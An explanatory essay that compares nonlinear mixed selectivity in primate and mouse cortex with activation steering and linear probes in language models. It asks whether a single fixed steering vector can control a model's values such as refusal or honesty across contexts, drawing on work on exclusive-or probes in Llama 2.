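# Mixed selectivity in neural populations and single-direction control of language models' values

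## The question and the background it needs

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Usually, an engineer works out one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, and adds it to the activations as the model produces each word. The model's weights and the user's prompt stay the same. Researchers have built steering vectors for sentiment, truthfulness, flattery of the user, refusal of harmful requests and many other traits. The method appeals to people who work on safety because a few hundred pairs of example texts are usually enough to build a vector.

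The same vector can have opposite effects in different conversations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a vector that made Google's Gemma 3 model answer "yes" more often to yes/no questions in a fresh chat, but "no" more often after a long role-play about the spiritual power of chakras.

Many neurons in association cortex, the parts of the brain that combine information from several sources, respond to combinations of variables, and the effect of a signal there can depend on the task. Researchers don't yet know whether the features behind a language model's refusals, honesty and values depend on context in similar ways, or whether one fixed vector can control them if they do. "Context" here means whatever else is true of the situation while the model represents the feature, including the topic,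 the task, the role the model is playing, the language and the earlier conversation.

### Activation vectors and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, and the vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Llama 2-7B-Chat, a Meta model that several early steering studies used, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

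The activity values of all the units in one layer at one moment make up an activation vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Neuroscientists treat the firing rates of the neurons they record the same way, which makes the comparison between brains and models possible.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as sharing a running total, the residual stream, which is the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. Each layer reads from the total by a linear projection, computes something, and adds the result back in. That result stays in the total unless a later layer deletes it. Steering works by adding one more term to the same sum.

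Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call each MLP neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's current activity. A neuron's contribution therefore varies with the input, whereas engineers normally add a steering vector at the same strength for every input, a practice called global steering.

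Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating a model's whole residual stream, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special standing, unlike individual neurons in cortex. Comparisons between the brain and the model work best for whole populations and directions in their activity, or between cortical neurons and the model's MLP neurons.

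### Reading a concept from a direction

A linear readout is the simplest way to extract information from an activation vector. It multiplies each activity value by a weight, sums the results and compares the sum with a threshold. A probe is a classifier, usually a linear readout, that researchers train on a model's activation vectors. For example, they run the model on true and false statements, record the activation vectors, and fit weights that separate the two groups. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe's score measures how far along that direction an activation vector lies.

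Probes often work well, which has encouraged the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Its best-known illustration comes from older word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature as a direction, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The strong version already has counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. The survey concludes that a claim of linearity is meaningful only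 if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data.

A small model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello seemed at first to represent the board nonlinearly, because linear probes that sorted black stones from white were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Probes that sorted "my" stones from "yours" reached 99 per cent. A black stone belongs to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next, so the direction that represents "mine" picks out black on one move and white on the next. The direction for "black" therefore reverses depending on whose turn it is.

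Researchers also mean different things by "linear". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) separates the claim that a feature is one-dimensional from the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and treats the second as deeper. Features that behave linearly combine by addition, and a more intense feature is a longer vector in the same direction. Steering relies on both properties. Hewitt's *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges them with experiments. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model for four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also trained pairs of vectors that each steer for their own task but, when summed, steer for an unrelated one. Increasing a vector's strength therefore need not produce more of the same effect. But Hewitt searched for these vectors, so they show what is possible in a network,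 and a vector made in the ordinary way may behave more linearly.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) uses "universality" to mean that a feature's direction stays the same across contexts and languages. This is the most important property for controlling values. Braun notes that without it, steering would need controls that change with the context. A feature can be perfectly linear within each context and still lack universality entirely.

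A good probe also does not guarantee a good steering vector. A probe shows that information is present, but only an intervention can show whether and how later layers use it. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied the outputs of single attention heads in three models, using five concepts. They found vectors that separated texts with a trait from texts without it very well, but that suppressed the trait when added, on average over many inputs. These vectors could still be used for steering if they were reversed. Torop and colleagues devised a way to identify them from their effect on later attention heads, and flipping the sign where the method called for it improved an established steering procedure in 27 of 30 experiments.

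### Making and adding a steering vector

Activation Addition, the earliest of the now standard methods for finding a steering direction, takes one pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one prompt's activation vector from the other's. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs, which gives a less noisy estimate. Other methods use the weights of a probe, or the main axis along which the differences between paired examples vary. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still chooses the difference of means as the simple and well-supported option.

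Braun's experiments show the procedure in practice. To make a vector for short-sightedness, he gave Llama 2-7B-Chat questions such as whether it would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. He ran each question twice, once with the letter of the impatient answer already filled in and once with the letter of the patient one, and recorded the residual stream at layer 13 at the position of that letter. The steering vector *v* is then

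*v* = (mean activation on examples with the trait) − (mean activation on examples without it).

Braun used 250 such pairs per vector. To steer, one replaces the activation vector *h* at the chosen layer with

*h* + α*v*,

where the number α sets the strength. A positive α should promote the trait and a negative one suppress it. If α is too large, the text degrades.

Suppose, in a three-dimensional example, that two inputs with the trait give the activation vectors (3, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 0), and two without it give (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0). The means are (4, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1), and the difference between them is *v* = (3, −1, 0). If a new input gives *h* = (2, 0, 5), steering adds α*v* to it, which produces (5, −1, 5) with α = 1 and (3.5, −0.5, 5) with α = 0.5. The third number is unchanged because both groups have the same average there.

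Now let a linear readout with weights *w* = (2, 1, 1) look at the result. Its sum was 9 before steering with α = 1 and is 14 after, a rise of 5. Take a quite different starting point, (−4, 7, 1), and the sum goes from 0 to 5, again a rise of 5. This holds for any starting point, since

*w* · (*h* + α*v*) = *w* · *h* + α(*w* · *v*),

and the last term does not contain *h*. At the layer where it enters, then, a steering vector shifts every linear readout by the same amount in every context. If its effect on behaviour varies, the cause must lie in what the rest of the network does with the shifted vector, and the rest of the network is not linear. Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, make the same point in general terms: one can reuse a fixed vector across contexts, but its effect depends on the current activations and the computation that follows.

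That effect can be large. Lu and colleagues derived a vector by contrasting a reasoning model's quick, correct solutions to mathematical problems with all its other attempts. When they used it to steer the model as it continued unpromising partial solutions, the share of continuations that reached the right answer rose from 26.6 to 66.0 per cent. They departed slightly from the plain formula by scaling the vector to the length of the current activation vector.

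Directional ablation is the other common intervention. It removes the part of an activation vector that lies along a chosen direction and keeps the remainder, which is at right angles to that direction. In the example above, ablation subtracts 0.6 times *v* from (2, 0, 5), giving (0.2, 0.6, 5), but it adds 1.9 times *v* to (−4, 7, 1). Because the size and sign of the change depend on the input, ablation and addition can give different results with the same vector. Both can also disturb other traits, partly because a model may store more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions.

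### Three meanings of "value"

The word "value" has three different meanings in these literatures. In work on AI safety, a model's values are its dispositions, such as whether it tells the truth, avoids doing harm, and acts with care for others. Psychologists use the word for what people hold important in life, such as security, achievement or tradition, and measure it with questionnaires, which researchers now also give to language models. In neuroscience and reinforcement learning, value is the amount of reward that an animal or a program can expect from a state or an action. A "value neuron" in a paper on monkeys, for example, tracks how much juice the monkey expects and has nothing to do with values like honesty.

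In the question of steering a model's values, "values" refers to the model's dispositions and to the human values that psychologists measure. Expected reward is only a variable in experiments on the brain, and calling it "reward" rather than "value" helps avoid confusion.

A model's questionnaire answers can differ from its dispositions, so a vector that makes it describe itself as cautious does not necessarily make it cautious. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same vectors at the same dose while four open-weight models either answered questionnaires about taking risks or performed a task that involved taking them. They compared nine ways of making the vectors and found that the directions that changed the questionnaire answers were largely separate from those that changed behavior on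 the task.

### What global steering has to achieve

Any claim of global steering needs to survive an experiment of that form, which tests whether adding the same vector shifts the same behaviour in the same direction, and by a similar amount, in every context that matters.

To measure the shift, Braun subtracts the logit of the answer that does not display the trait from the logit of the answer that does, once with steering and once without, and calls the change in this difference the effect size. Suppose steering moves the difference from −2 to +0.5 in one context and from −6 to −3.5 in another. The model changes its answer only in the first context, but the effect size is +2.5 in both, so the vector passes. If the difference had instead gone from −6 to −7 in the second context, the effect size there would have been −1 and the vector would have failed.

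Averages hide failures of this kind, so Braun also reports the share of inputs that steering moves in the wrong direction. Torop and colleagues report that this share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent in earlier work by Tan and colleagues (2024), depending on the model, dataset and layer. Unequal effects are a problem even when they are all in the right direction. If a vector works five times as strongly in one context as in another, no single α suits both, because an α large enough for the weaker context may ruin the text in the stronger one.

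Which contexts matter depends on what the vector is used for. A company that wants its model to refuse requests for help with weapons needs the refusal to hold in role-play, foreign languages and long conversations, where people will try to get round it, but a linguist studying sentiment in film reviews can ignore those contexts. Nobody can test every context, so a vector that has passed every test may still fail in a new one, but one well-documented reversal is enough to show that it is not a general control.

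Neuroscientists have studied context-dependent codes for longer than language-model researchers have, and they have developed measures for them, such as training a readout in some conditions and testing it in others. Their work provides hypotheses and methods, but a finding about monkey cortex cannot show that Llama or Gemma works the same way. Researchers can test the models directly, since models are far easier to experiment on than brains. With an open-weight model, they can record every unit, replay a conversation exactly, and add the vector or leave it out.

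## Mixed selectivity in cortex and the linear readout

A neuron is selective for a variable if its firing rate changes with that variable. Near the inputs of the sensory systems and the outputs of the motor system, many neurons are selective for only one variable, such as the orientation of a line. In association cortex, and especially in the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, most neurons respond to several variables. *Why neurons mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) points out that training a monkey on one demanding task engages about 40 per cent of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons. If those neurons served only that task, the monkey would run out of prefrontal cortex after two or three tasks.

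### Pure, linear and nonlinear mixing

Suppose a monkey sees picture A or picture B while following one of two rules. The table gives invented firing rates, in spikes per second, for four neurons.

| Neuron | Rule 1, A | Rule 1, B | Rule 2, A | Rule 2, B | A minus B, rule 1 | A minus B, rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Linear mixed | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
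| Nonlinear mixed, gated | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Nonlinear mixed, reversing | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | −10 |

The pure neuron's rate depends only on the picture. In the linear mixed neuron, rule 2 adds 10 spikes for either picture, so the rate is the sum of a picture part and a rule part. No such sum can produce the rates of the gated neuron or the reversing neuron. The gated neuron's rate rises above 10 only for picture A under rule 1, and the reversing neuron fires more for A under one rule and more for B under the other.

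*Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes how to classify a real neuron. The experimenter fits a regression that predicts the firing rate from the chosen variables, then adds the product of those variables, called the interaction term. If the product clearly improves predictions on data held back from the fit, the neuron mixes the variables nonlinearly. The classification depends on which variables the experimenter chose. A neuron that responds to the total amount of praise, written or spoken, is linear mixed if the experimenter treats written and spoken praise as two variables, and pure if the experimenter treats praise as one.

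Simple circuits can produce all three types. In the circuit that Tye and colleagues draw, one input neuron signals the picture, another signals the rule, and both send current to a third neuron. The third neuron is silent until the total current passes a threshold, above which its firing rate rises linearly with the current. If the inputs keep it above the threshold, its rate follows their sum, so it mixes them linearly. If neither input reaches the threshold alone but the two together do, it fires only for the combination, which is nonlinear mixing. Nonlinear mixing therefore needs no special mechanism, since almost any neuron has a threshold, and the branches and synapses of real neurons add further nonlinearities.

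### Exclusive-or and the linear readout

Take two neurons whose activities *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1. They have four joint states, and a yes/no function gives an answer for each state, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions. A linear readout that answers yes when *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* exceeds a threshold θ can compute 14 of them, including "*a* and *b*" and "*a* but not *b*". It can't compute exclusive-or, which is yes when exactly one of the two neurons is active, or its negation. For exclusive-or the weights would have to satisfy

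0 ≤ θ, *w*₁ > θ, *w*₂ > θ, and *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ θ.

But if both weights exceed θ, their sum exceeds 2θ, which is at least θ because θ isn't negative. That contradicts the last condition.

A third neuron that fires only when both of the others do has activity equal to the product *ab*. With it, the readout can form the sum *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, which is 1 when exactly one of the original neurons is active and 0 otherwise. A threshold of 0.5 turns this sum into exclusive-or. The readout can now compute all 16 functions, because *k*₀ + *k*₁*a* + *k*₂*b* + *k*₃*ab* has four adjustable coefficients and can be set to any value in each of the four states. A linear mixed neuron with activity *a* + *b* would add nothing, since the readout can already form that sum.

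Animals face problems of this kind. Tye and colleagues give the example of a mouse that smells banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath and later finds one of the two fruits. The rule "eat the fruit only if it matches the smell" is the negation of exclusive-or.

The same result can be described geometrically. The dimensionality of a set of activation vectors is the smallest number of axes needed to specify all their positions. With only pure and linear mixed neurons, the vectors for the four states form a parallelogram in a two-dimensional plane, and no straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. Adding the product neuron moves one corner off the plane, which raises the dimensionality to three and turns the parallelogram into a tetrahedron. A plane can then separate any set of corners from the rest.

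The gap widens quickly as problems get larger. If two variables have *k* values each, there are *k*² conditions, and Fusi and colleagues calculate that pure neurons can give at most 2*k* − 1 dimensions, counting one for the distance from the origin. With ten values each, pure neurons give at most 19 dimensions out of a possible 100. The number of functions a linear readout can compute grows exponentially with the dimensionality. But the mixed neurons have to differ from one another, because a thousand copies of the same product neuron add only one dimension.

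### The object-sequence experiment

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) looked for these extra dimensions in recordings of 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial the monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember both and their order through a delay. In recognition blocks another sequence followed, and the monkey released a bar if it matched the first. In recall blocks three objects appeared together, and the monkey had to look at the two it had seen, in the right order. Twelve possible sequences and two tasks made 24 conditions. A large proportion of the neurons showed nonlinear mixed selectivity. One responded mainly to objects A and D in second place, but only in recall blocks and only after object C.

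Rigotti and colleagues tested whether the population carried information about the task even when single neurons were not selective for it. A neuron is usually called selective for the task if its average rate over all sequences differs between recall and recognition. They added noise to each neuron's data so that these averages became equal while the differences between individual conditions remained. A linear classifier could still identify the task. Its accuracy was at chance early in the trial and rose towards its level on the original data, close to 100 per cent, as the monkey had more objects to remember. The reversing neuron in the table suggests how this can happen. It averages 15 spikes under both rules, but its rate for any given picture depends on the rule. A classifier that combines many such neurons, each with a different pattern over the twelve sequences, can recover the task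 for most of the sequences.

Measuring the dimensionality was harder, because noise spreads the activation vectors along every axis and makes a low-dimensional arrangement look high-dimensional. There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways of assigning yes or no to 24 conditions. Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many of these a linear classifier could learn and then reproduce on new trials, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimensionality. As they included more neurons, it levelled off near 24, the maximum. Simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same amount of noise gave fewer than 8. To extend the curve beyond 237 neurons, the team created more by swapping the object labels in the real data, after checking that this added no artificial dimensions.

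Rigotti and colleagues linked dimensionality to behaviour by comparing the monkeys' correct and error trials. The recognition task produced too few errors, so the comparison covers 121 neurons and the 12 conditions of the recall task. Dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. Yet a classifier trained on correct trials identified both objects just as well on error trials, so a probe for either object would not have revealed the errors. The difference in dimensionality remained when they subtracted the linear part of every neuron's response, but disappeared when they subtracted the nonlinear part.

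The monkeys seem to have still remembered the objects but been unable to use the combinations properly. The evidence is only correlational, because nobody disrupted the nonlinear part to see whether errors followed. Rigotti and colleagues suspect that influences outside the task disturbed the nonlinear part, and argue that nonlinear mixing is more vulnerable to such influences than pure selectivity.

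### What mixing costs

High dimensionality makes it easy to learn a new distinction but hard to apply a learned one in a new situation. Fusi and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons, one for each ear, and a readout that must tell which ear receives the louder sound. A readout trained on six noisy examples may fit the noise. If it receives only the difference between the two neurons' activity, it can learn the right boundary from the same examples.

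Random mixing can stop a linear readout from generalizing to new conditions at all. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) simulated neurons that mixed colour, shape and their combination at random. Linear classifiers could read all three variables, but a classifier trained on a variable under some conditions, such as blue stimuli, performed at chance under the others because the random code had no regular structure shared across conditions.

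Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) studied this trade-off between discrimination and generalization in model networks with random connections, and found that it depends on the share of inputs each neuron responds to. A fly's sense of smell shows why neither extreme works well. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, a review, considers a code in which each odour activates just one of the fly's 2,000 Kenyon cells, the neurons that represent odours in its learning centre. This code could represent at most 2,000 odours, and the fly would miss an odour whenever its one cell failed to fire. Two similar mixtures would also have no cells in common, so nothing the fly learned about one would apply to the other. Letting odours share cells solves these problems but makes the odours easier to confuse.

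Linear mixing has no such drawback, and some neuroscientists think it helps. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* connects linear mixed neurons with codes that generalize across social situations. Nonlinear mixing can improve reliability as well as flexibility. In *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) found that mixed populations produce far fewer decoding errors than unmixed ones for the same number of spikes.

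However, no brain could mix everything. Twenty yes/no variables have more than a million combinations. If the animal has two tasks that use ten of the variables each, 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 neurons would be enough, one for each combination within each task. Tye and colleagues propose that the brain reduces the number of neurons it needs in this way, by mixing only the variables that matter at the moment. In their account, electrical rhythms and chemicals such as dopamine make some neurons easier to excite in one context than in another. This mechanism is a theory, and the recordings of mixed neurons don't establish it.

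### How common nonlinear mixing is

Some recordings contain very little nonlinear mixing. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, recorded from two monkeys that compared the positions of two squares shown three seconds apart. A neuron counted as nonlinear if its response to position depended on whether the square came first or second. Only 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7 per cent) and 29 of 654 parietal neurons (4.4 per cent) met this criterion. At the test's significance threshold of 0.05, about 5 per cent would meet it by chance, so the parietal figure is no evidence of nonlinear mixing.

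The population code also differed little between the first and second squares. Dang and colleagues fitted a plane to the activation vectors for the eight positions, once for each square, and the angle between the two planes averaged 17 degrees in prefrontal cortex and 11 in parietal cortex. Their measure of interaction in prefrontal neurons was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on error trials, whereas one would expect a drop on error trials from Rigotti and colleagues' results. Dang and colleagues concede that a further drop might not have shown with so little mixing to begin with, and that they had fewer error trials.

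The experiments differ in ways that could explain part of the disagreement. Dang and colleagues tested interactions between two variables at a time, while the 24 conditions of the object-sequence experiment combined three. Besides position and order, they tested position and stage of the trial, and found that 11.5 per cent of prefrontal neurons and 5.7 per cent of parietal ones responded to position differently while the first square was on the screen than during the delay after it. Interactions between position and reward were about as common as expected by chance. The test of position and order excluded trials on which the squares didn't match, because the second square always appeared in the same place on those trials. It therefore did not cover the comparison that determined the reward. Dang and colleagues also tested each neuron individually for interactions, whereas Rigotti and colleagues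 pooled the whole population, where many weak interactions can add up.

Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues (2025) found much more mixing in *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*. They recorded from the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps to control gaze and attention, while two monkeys performed three different tasks in each session. Responses mixed task and position linearly on 38 per cent of recording channels and nonlinearly on 22 per cent. Another 32 per cent responded to the task alone and 6 per cent to position alone. The significance threshold was stricter, at 0.01 with a correction for multiple tests, so chance can't account for the nonlinear share. But each channel picked up several neurons, so one neuron that responds only to task and another that responds only to position can look like linear mixing if they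 share a channel. The screen also looked different in the memory task, which may account for some of the effect of task.

A task that requires exclusive-or might produce more nonlinear mixing. Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023), in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, trained mice to run through a virtual maze, remember whether its walls had been black or white, and turn towards the matching colour at the end. The same view at the junction therefore required a left turn on some trials and a right turn on others. With training, neurons that mixed the remembered colour with the current view emerged across most of the back of the cortex, even in the primary visual area. Their activity was more informative before correct choices than before wrong ones, which agrees with Rigotti and colleagues but not with Dang and colleagues.

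The best explanation so far for why studies disagree is Wójcik and colleagues' finding that the code changes with learning. They recorded 376 prefrontal neurons over several weeks while two monkeys learned an exclusive-or rule from scratch. Only a blue stimulus followed by a square, or a green one followed by a diamond, led to a reward. In early sessions the neurons mixed colour, shape and the combination more or less at random, and classifiers could read all three. By the end, colour and shape were harder to read, while the combination was as readable as before.

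Wójcik and colleagues then replaced blue and green with pink and khaki. At first, the neurons that distinguished blue from green were not the ones that distinguished pink from khaki. With practice, the two codes became more similar (their correlation across neurons rose from −0.15 to 0.37), until a classifier trained to distinguish blue from green could also distinguish pink from khaki. The monkeys in Rigotti and colleagues' study had learned their tasks in stages, and Wójcik and colleagues suggest that such training may preserve a high-dimensional code.

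After learning, many of these neurons responded to a nonlinear combination of colour and shape, yet the code had few dimensions. Counting nonlinear neurons is therefore a poor way to judge a code's dimensionality, and an even worse way to judge whether a direction changes with context.

### Separating the shared direction from the interaction

A short calculation isolates the part of a code that does change with context. Let *s* be +1 for picture A and −1 for picture B, and let *c* be +1 for rule 1 and −1 for rule 2. The average activation vector in each of the four conditions then has the form

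*h* = *h*₀ + *s* *u* + *c* *w* + *s* *c* *z*.

This involves no assumption about the brain, because four vectors on the right can reproduce any four averages on the left. Here *h*₀ is the overall average, *u* is the effect of the picture averaged over the rules, *w* is the effect of the rule averaged over the pictures, and *z* is the interaction component. To find the coding direction for the picture under one rule, subtract the vector for B from the vector for A and halve the result:

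½[*h*(+1, *c*) − *h*(−1, *c*)] = *u* + *c* *z*.

The terms *h*₀ and *w* have cancelled. In a pure or linear mixed neuron, A minus B is the same under both rules, so the neuron's entry in *z* is zero. A population of linear mixed neurons therefore has *z* = 0 and the same coding direction, *u*, in every context. This holds even if each neuron combines picture and rule in its own proportions and none can be interpreted alone. Only the interaction component can rotate the coding direction between contexts. The same argument applies to more than two contexts, but each context then has its own *z*.

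For the four neurons in the table, *u* = (5, 5, 5, 0) and *z* = (0, 0, 5, 5). The coding direction is (5, 5, 10, 5) under rule 1 and (5, 5, 0, −5) under rule 2. Suppose a readout uses the rule 1 direction as its weights. Under rule 1, picture A scores 600 and picture B scores 250, so a threshold of 425 separates them. Under rule 2, the scores are 400 and 350, both below the threshold, so the readout classifies both pictures as B. Lowering the threshold to 375 would separate them under rule 2, but their scores are only 50 apart, compared with 350 under rule 1.

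In general, the gap under the other rule is 2(*u* + *z*) · (*u* − *z*) = 2(|*u*|² − |*z*|²). It shrinks as *z* grows, and once *z* is longer than *u*, the readout swaps the pictures. But without *z*, no linear readout could compute the exclusive-or of picture and rule. In this small case, the trade-off between discrimination and generalization depends on the length of *z* relative to *u*.

Even a short *z* can supply the extra dimension if the noise is low enough. A code can therefore have the maximum dimensionality while its coding directions stay almost parallel, so the count of 24 dimensions in the object-sequence experiment doesn't show how far any direction turned. Measuring the turn requires other methods, such as testing a readout in contexts it wasn't trained on.

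Like the classification of neurons, the split between *u* and *z* depends on the choice of variable. In the Othello model, the direction for "black" reversed when the player to move changed. If *s* is the colour of a stone and *c* is the player to move, then *u* is zero for that part of the code, which lies entirely in *z*. If *s* is instead "mine or yours", the same activations have one fixed direction.

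A steering vector's direction depends on which contexts its examples come from. If they all come from context +1, the difference of means points along *u* + *z*. In context −1, the model's own direction is *u* − *z*, so adding this vector there steers the model only partly in the intended direction, or against it if *z* is longer than *u*. Drawing examples equally from both contexts cancels *z* and leaves *u*, which is the best single compromise. If 90 per cent of the examples come from context +1, the vector points along *u* + 0.8*z* and so retains most of the interaction component.

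## Whether language models mix features in the same way

Many neurons in language models also respond to several things at once. GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half the variance in activity for only 5,203 of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and researchers labeling neurons in other models have repeatedly found ones that respond to unrelated concepts. Interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They look like the mixed neurons of prefrontal cortex, but they can arise in several ways, not all of which would make a steering vector's meaning change with the context.

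### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. Suppose a layer of two neurons has to store three features, each either absent (0) or present (1). It can give them three directions, 120 degrees apart:

*f*₁ = (1, 0), *f*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *f*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, and each feature's linear readout uses that feature's direction as its weights. If only feature 1 is present, the three readouts give 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold of 0.25 sorts them correctly. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the readouts give 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which the threshold still sorts correctly but by a smaller margin. If all three are present, the directions cancel and every readout gives 0. The scheme therefore suits features that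 rarely occur together. It also works better in more dimensions, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, compared with −0.5 here.

The features interfere with one another, but each keeps the same direction. Switching feature 1 on adds (1, 0) to the activation vector whether or not the other two are on, so its interaction component is zero. Adding *f*₁ as a steering vector always raises the readout for feature 1 by 1 and lowers the other two by 0.5. The thresholds can still make the side effects depend on context. Adding 2*f*₁ when only feature 2 is present erases feature 2 by lowering its readout from 1 to 0, but it has no such effect when feature 2 is absent.

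Nonlinear mixed selectivity is a different problem from superposition. Suppose switching feature 1 on adds (1, 0) when feature 2 is absent but (0.5, 0.5) when it is present. No fixed vector can reproduce both changes, and extra dimensions would not help. A network can have either one alone or both.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition or nonlinear mixing. The first neuron in the example, whose activity is 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three features, is polysemantic because of superposition. But if two neurons store only two features, along (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), both neurons are polysemantic just because the features are rotated away from them. A network can also multiply two numbers, *x* and *y*, by approximating (*x* + *y*)²/4 and (*x* − *y*)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first. Its neurons respond to both numbers, and how strongly they respond to *x* depends on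 *y*. This is nonlinear mixing without superposition, because the two variables are represented in at least two dimensions.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues treat mixed selectivity in deep networks as support for superposition, and suggest that superposition may also underlie representations in the brain. The support is weak, because rotation and multiplication also produce mixed neurons. Testing whether one feature's direction changes with another feature requires varying the two together and checking whether the effect of one depends on the other.

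### Exclusive-or in Llama 2

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, ran an experiment of this kind in 2024. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had suggested that when a language model linearly represents two features, it often also linearly represents their exclusive-or, even when the exclusive-or has no obvious use. Marks found this implausible and ran the experiment to try to refute it.

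The question is closely tied to the interaction component *z*, which is multiplied by the product of two features in the formula for the average activation vectors. If the features *s* and *c* each take the values +1 and −1, their product *sc* is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, so *z* is the direction for their exclusive-or. If *z* is zero, no linear probe can read the exclusive-or reliably.

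Marks took about 1,500 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and about 1,500 negated ones, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each input had three features: the speaker, whether the statement contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks recorded the residual stream of Llama 2-13B at layer 14, at the final full stop, then trained linear probes on 80 per cent of the inputs and tested them on the others. The probes for exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two features holds, were perfect or nearly perfect in every case. This included the exclusive-or of "Alice is speaking" and "the statement is negated", a combination there is no evident reason for the model to track. The exclusive-or of "true" and "banana" was also readable in inputs that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

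In a further test, Marks averaged the activation vectors of the negated statements and subtracted that average from each one, then did the same for the affirmative statements. No linear probe could then detect negation, but probes could still detect the exclusive-or of negation with the speaker and with truth, so these interactions had directions of their own.

To check whether any large network would give this result by chance, Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter arrays and repeated the experiment. The shuffled model did not reproduce the result, so Marks rejected chance as the explanation. One objection is that shuffling destroys nearly everything the model has learned, including its ability to tell true statements from false. The control shows that the exclusive-ors depend on training, but not that the model uses them.

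A replication attempt gave a weaker result. Another researcher put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of 100,000 Amazon product reviews and probed a different model for the exclusive-or of the name and the review's sentiment. Probes for the name and the sentiment were each over 90 per cent accurate, but the probe for their exclusive-or reached at most 75 per cent. A linear readout can reach 75 per cent with no interaction component by computing "or", which matches exclusive-or on three of the four combinations. This preliminary result is therefore compatible with *z* = 0. Marks's statements were shorter and less varied than the reviews, so the probes trained on them may have picked up regularities that disappear in ordinary text.

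### Useful computation or by-product

Some exclusive-ors are useful. To classify "Paris is not in France" as true or false, a model has to combine information about Paris with the word "not", and Shah argued that an exclusive-or with negation may be what this requires. A bolder proposal is that early layers compute many combinations in advance because they have no information about which ones later layers will need.

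Other explanations treat the exclusive-ors as by-products. A model that recognizes Michael Jordan probably has a neuron that fires only when the first name is Michael and the last name is Jordan. A linear readout can combine this neuron with the two separate features to get their exclusive-or, as with the product neuron in the circuit for exclusive-or, although the model never needed it. Marks thought it most likely that probes add up weak signals from many features that each correlate with such a combination. Features might also interfere when the model computes them using the same attention head or MLP neuron, so that the presence of one slightly alters the vector the model writes for the other. If this change is systematic, it is an interaction component, and with thousands of dimensions a probe may be able to read it even if it is small.

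The by-product explanations fit the size of the signal better. Marks ranked the directions in activation space by how much the activation vectors varied along them. Negation lay along the first direction and the speaker along the third, but their exclusive-or began to appear only from the sixth onwards. A model also cannot represent every exclusive-or. A theorem by Forster implies that a model needs about 2^(*n*/2) dimensions to make all the exclusive-ors of *n* features linearly readable, including those of three or more features. Llama 2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, enough for at most 24 features.

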